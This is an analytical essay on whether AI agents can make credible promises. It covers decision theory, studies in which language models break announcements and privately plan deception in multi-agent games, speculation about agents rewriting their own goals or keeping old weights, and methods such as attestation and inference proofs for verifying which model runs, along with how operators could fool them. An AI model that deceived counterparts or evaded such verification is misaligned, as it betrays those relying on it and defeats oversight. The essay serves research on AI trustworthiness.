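Many promises have to be kept repeatedly. Suppose B promises not to reveal A's secret in any of its next hundred conversations, and that it has a 99 per cent chance of complying in each conversation, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps the whole promise is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If A should rely on B only when the chance is above one half, as in the investment example, B could credibly promise secrecy for at most 68 conversations. To have a 99 per cent chance of keeping the secret through all hundred, B would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of complying in each one.

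The assumption of independence matters. Suppose instead that B's operator has a 1 per cent chance of installing a faulty version that always reveals the secret, and that the normal version never does. The chance that B keeps the secret is still 99 per cent in any one conversation, but it is now also 99 per cent across all of them. To judge how reliable a long promise is, A therefore needs to know not only B's average compliance rate but also whether B's lapses are independent or have a common cause.

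Lapses can be scattered because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same weights can respond differently to the same input. Some services let operators reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's recent models reject requests that change it from the default. Removing the randomness would not necessarily help, because a system that always gave the same answer to the same question would also repeat its mistakes. Using a second program to check for lapses is more promising. If it caught and corrected nine out of ten before they took effect, B would comply 99.9 per cent of the time and have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret through all hundred conversations.

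### Binding the principal instead

Most of these obstacles come from how AI systems are currently deployed, and engineers can reduce or remove them. They can give an agent a scheduler, store its promises outside the context window, tell it who may cancel them, and check its actions before they take effect. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that better models also make fewer promises they cannot keep.

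A more lasting obstacle is that the principal can change or replace the agent. Better tools do not solve this, because the principal can take them away. A policy on who may release an agent from a promise does not solve it either. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, the operator's policy can give that power to anyone, so a principal that regretted B's promise could write a new policy that lets the principal release B.

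One reply is that A should get the promise from the principal. A company that promises to deliver data can switch to another model when the first is retired, so A no longer has to care which system does the work. The company may also be legally liable if the data never arrives. This is a good answer for many commercial promises, and it makes the question of what "I" refers to much less important.

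A principal can limit its freedom to replace an agent, as Anthropic has done with its own models. It gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it lists Claude Opus 5.5 for retirement no sooner than September 22, 2027, although it calls these dates tentative. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But a model whose weights are stored can carry out a promise only if someone runs it. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users since retiring it in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. None of these commitments prevents an operator from changing an agent's instructions.

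If the principal makes a commitment, A also needs a reason to believe it, and that promise needs the same kinds of support as B's. Some promises depend on what both the principal and B do. For example, an AI system's promise to erase private information is worth little if its operator keeps a copy of the conversation, so A would need separate promises from the operator and the system.

A powerful AI system might also have no principal, or might act for another AI system that is no easier to hold to its promises. If it could rewrite its own weights and instructions, it would have the same power over its future conduct that a company has over an agent today. Others could then rely on its promises only if they had reason to think it had given up that power or would not use it to get out of them.

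## Whether an agent keeps a promise when breaking it pays

Suppose B has a working tool for sending the data, remembers its promise, and has an operator who doesn't interfere. B must still choose to send the data. In the investment example, B made the promise so that A would invest. Once A has invested, the promise has served that purpose, and B gets 10 by keeping it but 14 by breaking it.

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it looks best to an agent making it but no longer looks best when the agent has to carry it out. One cause is a change in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes research suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it is close. Suppose an agent divides the value of each reward by one plus the number of days it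 has to wait. On day 0, a reward of 10 due on day 10 is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and a reward of 15 due on day 12 is worth 15/13, or 1.15, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger is worth 15/3, or 5, so the agent takes the smaller one.

A developer could avoid this by building an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate, as the two states did in the example of preventive war. If each day counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, the agent prefers the larger reward on both day 0 and day 10. But constant discounting would not help B, whose preferences never change. B gains from betrayal because A has already invested, and nothing B does now can affect that investment.

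### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which an agent has good reason to form an intention but no reason to act on it. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will reliably detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will reach your account tomorrow morning, after which you are free to change your mind.

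Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. It would only make you ill. If you can foresee this tonight, you cannot intend to drink it, and you get nothing. You also cannot plan to form the intention now and drop it later, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink.

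Kavka does not let you arrange a penalty for failing to drink, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make yourself forget the relevant facts, so you would have to bind yourself just by deciding to. He thinks you can't, because he regards intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. A reward for having an intention therefore cannot create it, just as a reward for holding a belief cannot make you believe it. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that ordinary rational agents could not form this intention just by deciding to.

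B has the same difficulty if A can read its intentions. B would benefit from sincerely intending to send the data, because A would then invest. But if B always does whatever benefits it most at the time, it can foresee that it will withhold the data, so it cannot sincerely intend to send it.

### Plans and policies

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must always choose the act that has the best payoff at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that adopting a plan can make it rational to carry the plan out, even if adopting it doesn't change the payoffs. This idea is called resolute choice. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational agent follows whichever decision procedure serves it best overall. Someone who sticks to plans that were worth adopting gets the billionaire's million dollars and a day's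 illness, while someone who always picks the best remaining act gets nothing, so they conclude that drinking the toxin is rational.

In Bratman's version, whether it is rational to stick to a plan depends on how the agent will see matters once the plan is over. A person who keeps spending money meant for retirement will regret it, so it is rational to keep saving. But someone who took the million and poured the toxin away would have little to regret. B would also have little to regret, since it would have 14 instead of 10, unless it cared about A or expected to deal with A again. Bratman's argument is therefore better at explaining why an agent should resist temptation for its own benefit than why it should keep a promise to someone else.

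Many people find it absurd that a rational person would drink a toxin for nothing, and *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's answers. Their defenders can reply that anyone who accepts this criticism will fail the scan. Both sides can be correct, because the criticism is about which *act* is best once the money has arrived and the reply is about which *kind of agent* does best. Forecasting what AI systems will do requires knowing whether developers can build agents that stick to their plans, and whether anyone would want to, but it doesn't require settling which of these is "rational".

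Other theorists have designed decision procedures that choose a whole policy instead of one act at a time. Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that an agent can have reason to cooperate even where cooperating causes no benefit, if others' choices depend on an accurate prediction of its own. Later proposals include updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used, including in other agents' predictions. If A predicts B by working through B's procedure, the same procedure produces both A's prediction and B's act.

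Suppose that A invests only when it predicts that B will honour the promise, and that its prediction is correct with probability *s*. If A doesn't invest, B withholds the data and gets 4. On average, B then gets 10*s* + 4(1 − *s*) if its policy is to honour the promise and 4*s* + 14(1 − *s*) if its policy is to betray A. Honouring is better when *s* is above 0.625. If B reasons this way and A predicts it correctly 70 per cent of the time, B will keep its word, even though it could get 4 more by betraying A once A has invested.

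By the same reasoning, B should betray an A whose predictions are right only 60 per cent of the time. B should also betray an A that invests in anyone who makes a promise, because B's policy then doesn't affect whether A invests. A policy-selecting agent therefore keeps its promises to those who can predict whether it will, but it is not necessarily honest or kind.

### How well others must recognise a promise-keeper

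Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) makes a similar argument about dispositions. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards others who share it, because this brings the most utility one can get in practice from dealing with them, and it is then rational to act on that disposition. Gauthier calls an agent with this disposition a constrained maximiser. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with those it takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever brings it the most utility, so it always defects.

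Which type does better depends on how well agents can recognise each other's type. Dividing the payoffs in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma by three gives 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for joint cooperation, 1/3 for joint defection and 0 for being exploited. Suppose agents meet at random and a share *r* of them are constrained maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes the other for a constrained maximiser with probability *q* and is exploited. In all other meetings, both agents defect and get 1/3.

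A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 when it achieves cooperation and loses 1/3 when it falls victim to exploitation. Its expected payoff is therefore:

1/3 + *rp*(1/3) − (1 − *r*)*q*(1/3)

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it exploits someone, so its expected payoff is:

1/3 + *rq*(2/3)

The first is larger when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives the condition:

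*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as being exploited. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, for example, constrained maximisers average 0.45 and straightforward ones 0.40. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, the averages are 0.38 and 0.43, so straightforward maximisers do better.

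For other payoffs, let *u″* be the value of joint cooperation and *u′* that of joint defection, and keep 1 and 0 for exploiting and being exploited. The condition then becomes:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The first term compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximisers lose to exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With the original payoffs, the required ratio changes as follows.

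| Constrained maximisers in the population | Ratio that *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Even when almost everyone in a population is a constrained maximiser, *p*/*q* must be above 2 for constrained maximisers to do better. If others can't see an agent's disposition, *p* and *q* are equal, and constrained maximisers do worse however many of them there are. A disposition to keep promises therefore benefits an agent only if others can detect it. The first promise-keepers in a population of opportunists would need to be especially good at recognising one another.

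Detection matters just as much in the toxin puzzle. Wapner (2024) replaces Kavka's perfect scanner with a lie detector that makes mistakes, and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 70 to 80 per cent. If the detector is right 75 per cent of the time, someone who truly intends to drink the toxin has a 75 per cent chance of getting the million dollars, compared with 25 per cent for someone who lies about it. The difference is worth $500,000 on average, so being someone who would drink is worthwhile for anyone who would accept a day's illness for less than that. If the detector were no better than a coin toss, intending to drink would not improve the chance of getting the money.

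*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* reports that the part of Gauthier's programme that has met the most scepticism is his claim that rational agents would choose a disposition that constrains their later choices, and that he does not specify how they would do so. People cannot simply decide to become trustworthy, however much they would benefit, but an AI system that could edit its own code or weights might be able to.

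### Rewriting oneself

Self-modification resembles hiring a hypnotist to implant an intention, which Kavka ruled out in his toxin puzzle. An agent can modify itself without accepting any unusual theory of rationality. If A can verify the change before deciding, B has the same reason to make it as to give any other proof that it will keep its promise.

However, if A studied B's code on Monday and will decide on Wednesday without looking again, B cannot affect A's decision by rewriting its code on Tuesday. B would have no reason to make the rewrite if it cared only about what its acts cause. If B were a policy-selecting agent, it might still keep the promise, because A's prediction on Monday already depended on B's policy.

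An agent that has rewritten itself once may be able to do so again. How serious this problem is depends on what the agent changed. Suppose B keeps its old goals and only adds a rule to send the data. After A has invested, deleting the rule will be worth 4 to B under those goals. The rule binds B only if deleting it is impossible or carries a penalty of more than 4.

Suppose instead that B changes its goals, so that it counts a broken promise as a loss of 5. Betrayal is now worth 14 − 5, or 9, to B, and honouring the promise is worth 10. B could still restore its old goals, as the objection says, but it would have no motive to, because it would judge that change by its new goals. It would foresee that restoring the old goals would lead it to betray, which it now values at 9 rather than 10.

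This protection fails if the loss is too small. If B had made the loss only 3, betrayal would be worth 11 and B would still betray. A loss of 5 would also be too small if the reward for betrayal rose from 14 to 20. B could make its aversion to breaking the promise absolute, but then it might send the data even after A had said not to.

The effects of changing a neural network's weights are hard to foresee, so B might also end up with a goal slightly different from the one it intended. B's developer could reverse the change, whatever B's goals are. And B could have kept a copy of its old weights to run once A had invested. A would therefore need evidence that the rewrite worked, that no one will undo it, and that the rewritten system is the one that will act.

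A binding change doesn't have to be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, so threats can no longer influence him. The robber's only sensible course is to leave before the police arrive, and the drug can then wear off. Similarly, B only has to keep its new goals until it has sent the data.

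### Announcements that the models did not choose

Current language models get their dispositions mainly from their developers' training, not from rewriting themselves. Two experiments have tested whether this training makes models do what they said they would do.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models the rules of six games, each played once by a group of three to five players. Each prompt gave the action the model had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. Averaged across all games and models, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

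Many of these broken promises would have harmed nobody. In one game, each of three fishermen may catch up to five fish, but if they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose the model has announced a catch of two and each of the others has announced four. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and everyone is better off, but this still counts as a broken promise in the experiment.

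Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the departures by their effects, assuming that the other players did what they had announced. Models departed from their announcements in 72.9 per cent of cases where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38.4 per cent of cases where they could gain only at the group's expense. The lower figure is more relevant to B, which can gain only by harming A.

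The headline figure also needs a baseline, because a player that ignored its announcement would still sometimes match it by chance. The experiment covered every possible announcement about equally, so such a player would depart from its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five-sixths of the time in the three games with six options. The average is 66.7 per cent, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. That model's results are therefore consistent with an agent that disregarded its announcement and looked for the best payoff. A could not rely on such an agent, even though it isn't planning to betray A.

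The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. GPT-5.1 classified the reasoning in 20,428 cases in which a model departed from its announcement. In 50 per cent of them the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4 per cent it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging the change. In 30 per cent it described the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". In the remaining 16 per cent the model openly described breaking a promise or reasoned strategically about doing so. This last group made up 40 per cent of the departures by Qwen3-235B but only 2 per cent of those by GPT-5-nano.

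However, a model's failure to mention that it was breaking a promise is weak evidence that it was unaware of doing so, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. The reasoning also did not always match the choice. In one example, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would catch zero fish. It then wrote that catching more would violate its promise and that zero was optimal, but its recorded choice was five.

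The main limitation is that the researchers assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break one of its own, but this does not follow, because a model might treat an assigned announcement as an arbitrary fact about the game. No sensible player would have made some of the assigned announcements, such as the one that would destroy the lake.

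### Announcements that the models made themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed this limitation. They had groups of five agents play ten rounds of one of the same six games. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would say. The agents then made public announcements in turn and chose their actions after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards they learned what the others had done and gave each of them a trust score, which they saw when planning the next round. The experiment used three models and produced about 126,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

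The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: players split a restaurant bill equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar: going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons: the fishing game | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
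| Volunteer's Dilemma: one player must bear a cost or all suffer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods: players pay into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort determines the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was generally reliable or unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the Weakest Link game but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements least often of the three models in the fishing game but most often in every other game. A model's record in one kind of situation is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another, which makes it harder to recognize who will keep a promise, as Gauthier's argument requires.

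A low rate of broken promises doesn't always mean that a model gave up a gain to keep a promise. In the Weakest Link game, each player gets three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. The Claude agents all announced an effort of 5, kept to it, and got 5 each. An agent that reduced its effort to 4 would have got 4. No agent could have gained by breaking its promise, so the perfect score shows only that the agents coordinated well.

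A high rate of broken promises doesn't necessarily mean that agents are exploiting each other. In the Diner's Dilemma, an agent gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one, whatever the others order, but everyone gets 2 if all order the expensive dish and 3 if nobody does. The GPT and Llama agents both broke almost all their announcements. The GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, which benefits the agent at the others' expense, and they got 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and got nearly 3 each.

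The Public Goods game is a better test, because a player always earns more in a given round by breaking a promise to contribute. Each player has five tokens and gets back only 0.3 of a token for each one it contributes to the pool. In the first round, the Claude agents all announced a contribution and then gave nothing. By the tenth round, they were breaking only 8 per cent of their announcements, and their average payoff of 6.07 implies an average contribution of about two tokens. They were mostly keeping their promises even though breaking them would have earned more in that round, but they may have done so because they expected further rounds.

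The GPT agents broke only 5 per cent of their announcements in the tenth round, but they had become truthful by promising very little. Their average payoff of 5.03 implies that they were contributing almost nothing. Something similar happened when one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents. In the first round, both models broke around nine in ten of their announcements. By the fourth, all the agents were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5, although each agent's payoff was still only 2.

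When agents in single-model groups broke their word, they had already planned to do so in private in about 79 per cent of cases, pooled across the 18 combinations of model and game. The agents in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* seemed unaware that they were breaking their word, but that may have been because their announcements were assigned and their answers were short. The planning prompt, however, asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

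In mixed groups, some models seemed to take announcements more seriously than others. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent averaged 0.82 when playing with four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think Llama treated announcements as commitments to coordinate around, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. That explanation cannot be complete, since two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents averaged 4.38, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. Still, these gaps suggest that agents from different developers cannot assume they mean the same thing when they announce what they will do.

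### What training might change

In both experiments, the models had instructions to maximise their own payoffs, so a model that kept a promise when doing so lowered its payoff would have been disobeying them. The results therefore do not show how often models would break promises if a principal had asked them to be trustworthy. They do suggest that any disposition to keep promises that these models acquired in training was too weak to override an ordinary instruction to maximise a payoff. This should worry A, because B's principal could easily give that instruction without telling anyone.

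The results are much weaker evidence about future systems. The models had nothing real at stake, making an announcement carried no penalty, and they had no way to bind themselves or prove their sincerity. Developers may also train later models specifically to keep promises. *When Agents Lie* cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to reduce deception in conversations of several turns. Deception is related to promise-breaking but different from it, because an agent can make a promise sincerely and later change its mind.

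A developer training a model to keep promises would also need to choose the reward carefully. If the reward depended only on whether the model did what it had announced, the model could earn the full reward by announcing that it would contribute nothing, as the GPT agents in effect learned to do. To be useful to A, B would have to learn to make promises worth relying on as well as to keep them. The developer could check for this by measuring how much an agent promised and delivered when it would gain by breaking its word, including in kinds of situations it had not encountered in training.

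## Proving which AI system is running

Suppose a developer has trained a network that reliably keeps its promises, even when it could gain by breaking them. This helps A only if A knows that B's decisions come from that network. B could publish the network's weights, or only a hash of them (a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if even one weight changed), and promise to act only through that network. But A couldn't tell from the weights or the hash which network wrote the message it just received.

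Customers of AI companies already have this problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money by departing from what it advertises, such as using a smaller model, less precise weights or a different hidden prompt, or returning a stored answer to an earlier question. If a provider does this only occasionally, its customers cannot detect it from the text alone. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when some companies served the model Kimi K2, its tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference version.

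Suppose A has tested the published network and thinks it would keep a promise with probability 0.95, but thinks an unknown network would do so with probability 0.2. If A thinks there is only a 0.3 probability that B runs the published network, it should put the probability that B keeps its word at 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.425. A needs a probability of at least 0.5 to invest, so it should not. Conclusive proof that B runs the published network would raise the probability to 0.95. But if A thought the published network kept only 40 per cent of its promises, it should not invest even with that proof.

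### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can keep data secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, for example, presents tools for protecting the company's model weights and its users' data. The hardware can also issue an attestation, which is signed evidence that particular software is running on it.

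Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to let developers prove that their agents run a particular guardrail, a program that screens what an agent receives and sends. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measurement. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. Signed report. After the program has handled a request, the hardware produces a document containing that hash and a second hash, which covers the request and the response. It signs the document with a key that the program's owner cannot normally reach.
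3. Comparison. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware platform's public certificate. It then computes both hashes itself, from the published program and from the messages it has seen, and compares them with those in the document.

The first hash would not match if the owner had changed the program, and the second would not match if the owner had changed the response. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks detected every change. The report must also be recent, or B could reuse one from before it switched networks. A can prevent this by including a new random number in each request.

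Attestation is quick and inexpensive. In these tests, producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking one took 5 milliseconds, though the protected environment made the agent and its guardrail 25 to 38 per cent slower. The server cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was 18.5 times the price of an ordinary one.

An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. Jin and colleagues measured the guardrail but not the developer's agent, which they loaded afterwards so that it could stay private. The agent's language model ran elsewhere and was called over the internet. A would therefore have learned which program screened B's messages but not which language model wrote them.

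B would need a system that also measures its weights. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe one they built on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips. It combines hashes of an agent's code, model, prompts and other components into a single attested identity. But in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) caution that protecting the model does not automatically protect the rest of an agent. If B's stored memory lay outside the protected area, someone could delete its record of a promise without changing the model that A had checked.

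### When the promisor owns the hardware

A must trust whoever vouches for the signature. According to Song, this means trusting the chip maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Jin and colleagues trusted Amazon, whose servers they rented, to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. Bodea and colleagues assumed the hardware works as intended and did not try to defend against physical or side-channel attacks.

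These assumptions are reasonable when a developer rents a server from a large cloud company that has little interest in the developer's promises. They are much weaker when B's principal owns the hardware, because the party with the most to gain from a false report then has unlimited physical access to the chip. If it extracted the signing key, it could produce valid reports for a network it wasn't running. A principal that made its own chips, or could put pressure on the manufacturer, might not need to break into one. In that case, an attestation would be worth little more to A than the principal's word.

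A and B could put the machine in a building run by a third party, but A would then have to trust that party. Whether attestation is good enough depends on how much B could gain by breaking its promise. If forging a report costs a million dollars, attestation may be enough when B could gain a thousand dollars, but not when it could gain a billion.

### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs show that a particular trained network produces a particular output from a particular input, without requiring anyone to trust the hardware. If the proof reveals nothing else about the computation, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

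Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each of a network's layers separately. A layer is one stage of the calculation, and its output is the next layer's input. The procedure is as follows:

1. B publishes a fingerprint of its weights. Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it fixes only the weights and places no limit on what B does with them.
2. B runs the network and makes a fingerprint of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
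3. For each layer, B proves that the weights it used match the published fingerprint, and that they turn the layer's input into its output.
4. A checks every proof. It also checks that each layer starts from the numbers the previous one produced, and that the last fingerprint matches the reply it received.

A could check a layer by repeating the calculation, but it would need the weights and as much computing power as B. Proof systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck, which works because most of a network's calculations are long sums. Suppose B claims that 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy* adds up to 11 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6.)

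B first adds up the two cases for *y* and sends A the result, 5*x* + 3. A checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. A then picks a random value for *x*, say 4, which makes 5*x* + 3 equal to 23. B puts 4 into the original expression and sends the result, 8 + 7*y*. A checks that its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23. Finally, A picks a random value for *y*, say 5, which makes 8 + 7*y* equal to 43, and confirms that the original expression is also 43 when *x* is 4 and *y* is 5.

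If B had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false expression in place of 5*x* + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression could match the true one for at most one value of *x*. In practice A picks *x* from an enormous range of numbers, so it would almost certainly pick a value where the two differ, and B would then have to defend a second false total. B uses the fingerprints to prove the values needed for the last step. The method saves no work with four terms, but a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

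Some parts of a network, such as exponentials, are not sums or products. B handles these by proving that every input-output pair it used appears in a published table of correct pairs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

### What a proof costs

Proving a computation takes much longer than doing it. Xia and colleagues explain that the prover must account for every intermediate number, and that proofs use a kind of arithmetic for which AI chips were not designed. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, while the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B has a width of 5,120. (A parameter is, roughly, a single weight.)

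Other systems have produced proofs for much larger models. The 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that needs 40 to 64 times less time, or about 0.47 to 0.75 picoseconds. Solberg also describes FlashProve, which Anthropic released at about the same time.

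| System | Model | Proving speed | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | 30 | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 0.7 | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 111 tokens a second | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |

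Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim, not peer-reviewed, that it can prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, or about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the systems use different hardware and prove slightly different things. Some of the improvement since 2024 comes from faster graphics chips.

At 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token, proving 1,000 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 19 seconds (0.6 × 10⁻¹² × 32 × 10⁹ × 1,000). At zkLLM's rate, it would take 16 minutes. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so B could easily afford to prove the few messages that matter most in a negotiation. But the token count includes everything the network reads as well as what it writes. If B based its decision on a 100,000-token record, the proof would take at least 32 minutes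 at the faster rate, and probably longer because part of the work grows with the square of the length.

### What the proofs hide and what they check

Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of an encoded copy of the model's weights, and any half of this copy is enough to reconstruct all the weights. Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight. This doesn't matter if B has already published its weights, but a company that wants to keep its model secret could not use Sable for long.

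FlashProve hides the weights, but it checks less. By default, each proof covers only one token, the one the network ranks highest after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it can't detect whether someone has cut the reply short. If B's network wrote "I will send the data on Friday, unless I receive a better offer", its operator could delete everything after "Friday" and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs also cover where the network stopped writing, so A would detect the cut.

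Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. This changes the model slightly. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the two versions had the same most likely next token in 86.3 per cent of positions. B can prove the identity of only the whole-number version, so A should test that version before relying on it.

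Song tries to avoid this by proving random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also propose sampling, which requires less computation than full proofs. Song's system is designed to hide the weights, but the mathematical proof that its fastest version does so is unfinished.

At the default setting of Song's approach, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. The check would catch a company that uses a cheaper model for a whole reply, which is the kind of cheating Song has in mind. But B's operator might need to change only a "no" to a "yes". Reducing the tolerance to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive, and a single changed word could still get through.

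### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

If A has a copy of B's weights, it can run the network on the same input and compare the results. But because of rounding, an honest rerun can produce different text. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, though, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, so the rounding can vary between runs. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study in which one model, with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

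Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for these differences. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If A and B agree on the seed, the number that determines the noise, A can recompute the totals for every token in B's reply. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

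When a token in B's reply doesn't match A's, A measures the gap between the two tokens' totals. Suppose B's reply contains "no", but A's totals are 7.31 for "yes" and 7.30 for "no". Rounding could easily explain a gap that small, but it would be an unlikely explanation if the total for "no" were 4.30. A averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest machines.

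With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. It was less reliable at detecting a slight increase in randomness when the two sides used different graphics chips. B does no extra work, and A's check is faster than the original run because A can process the whole reply at once instead of one token at a time.

An agreed seed also prevents B's operator from rerunning the network on the same question until it gives an answer the operator likes. If the network breaks its promise in 1 per cent of runs, an operator who could choose the seed would need about 100 attempts on average to get a betrayal that passes every check. Sable derives the seed partly from a random number that A supplies. The operator could still refuse to answer until it got a favourable seed, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

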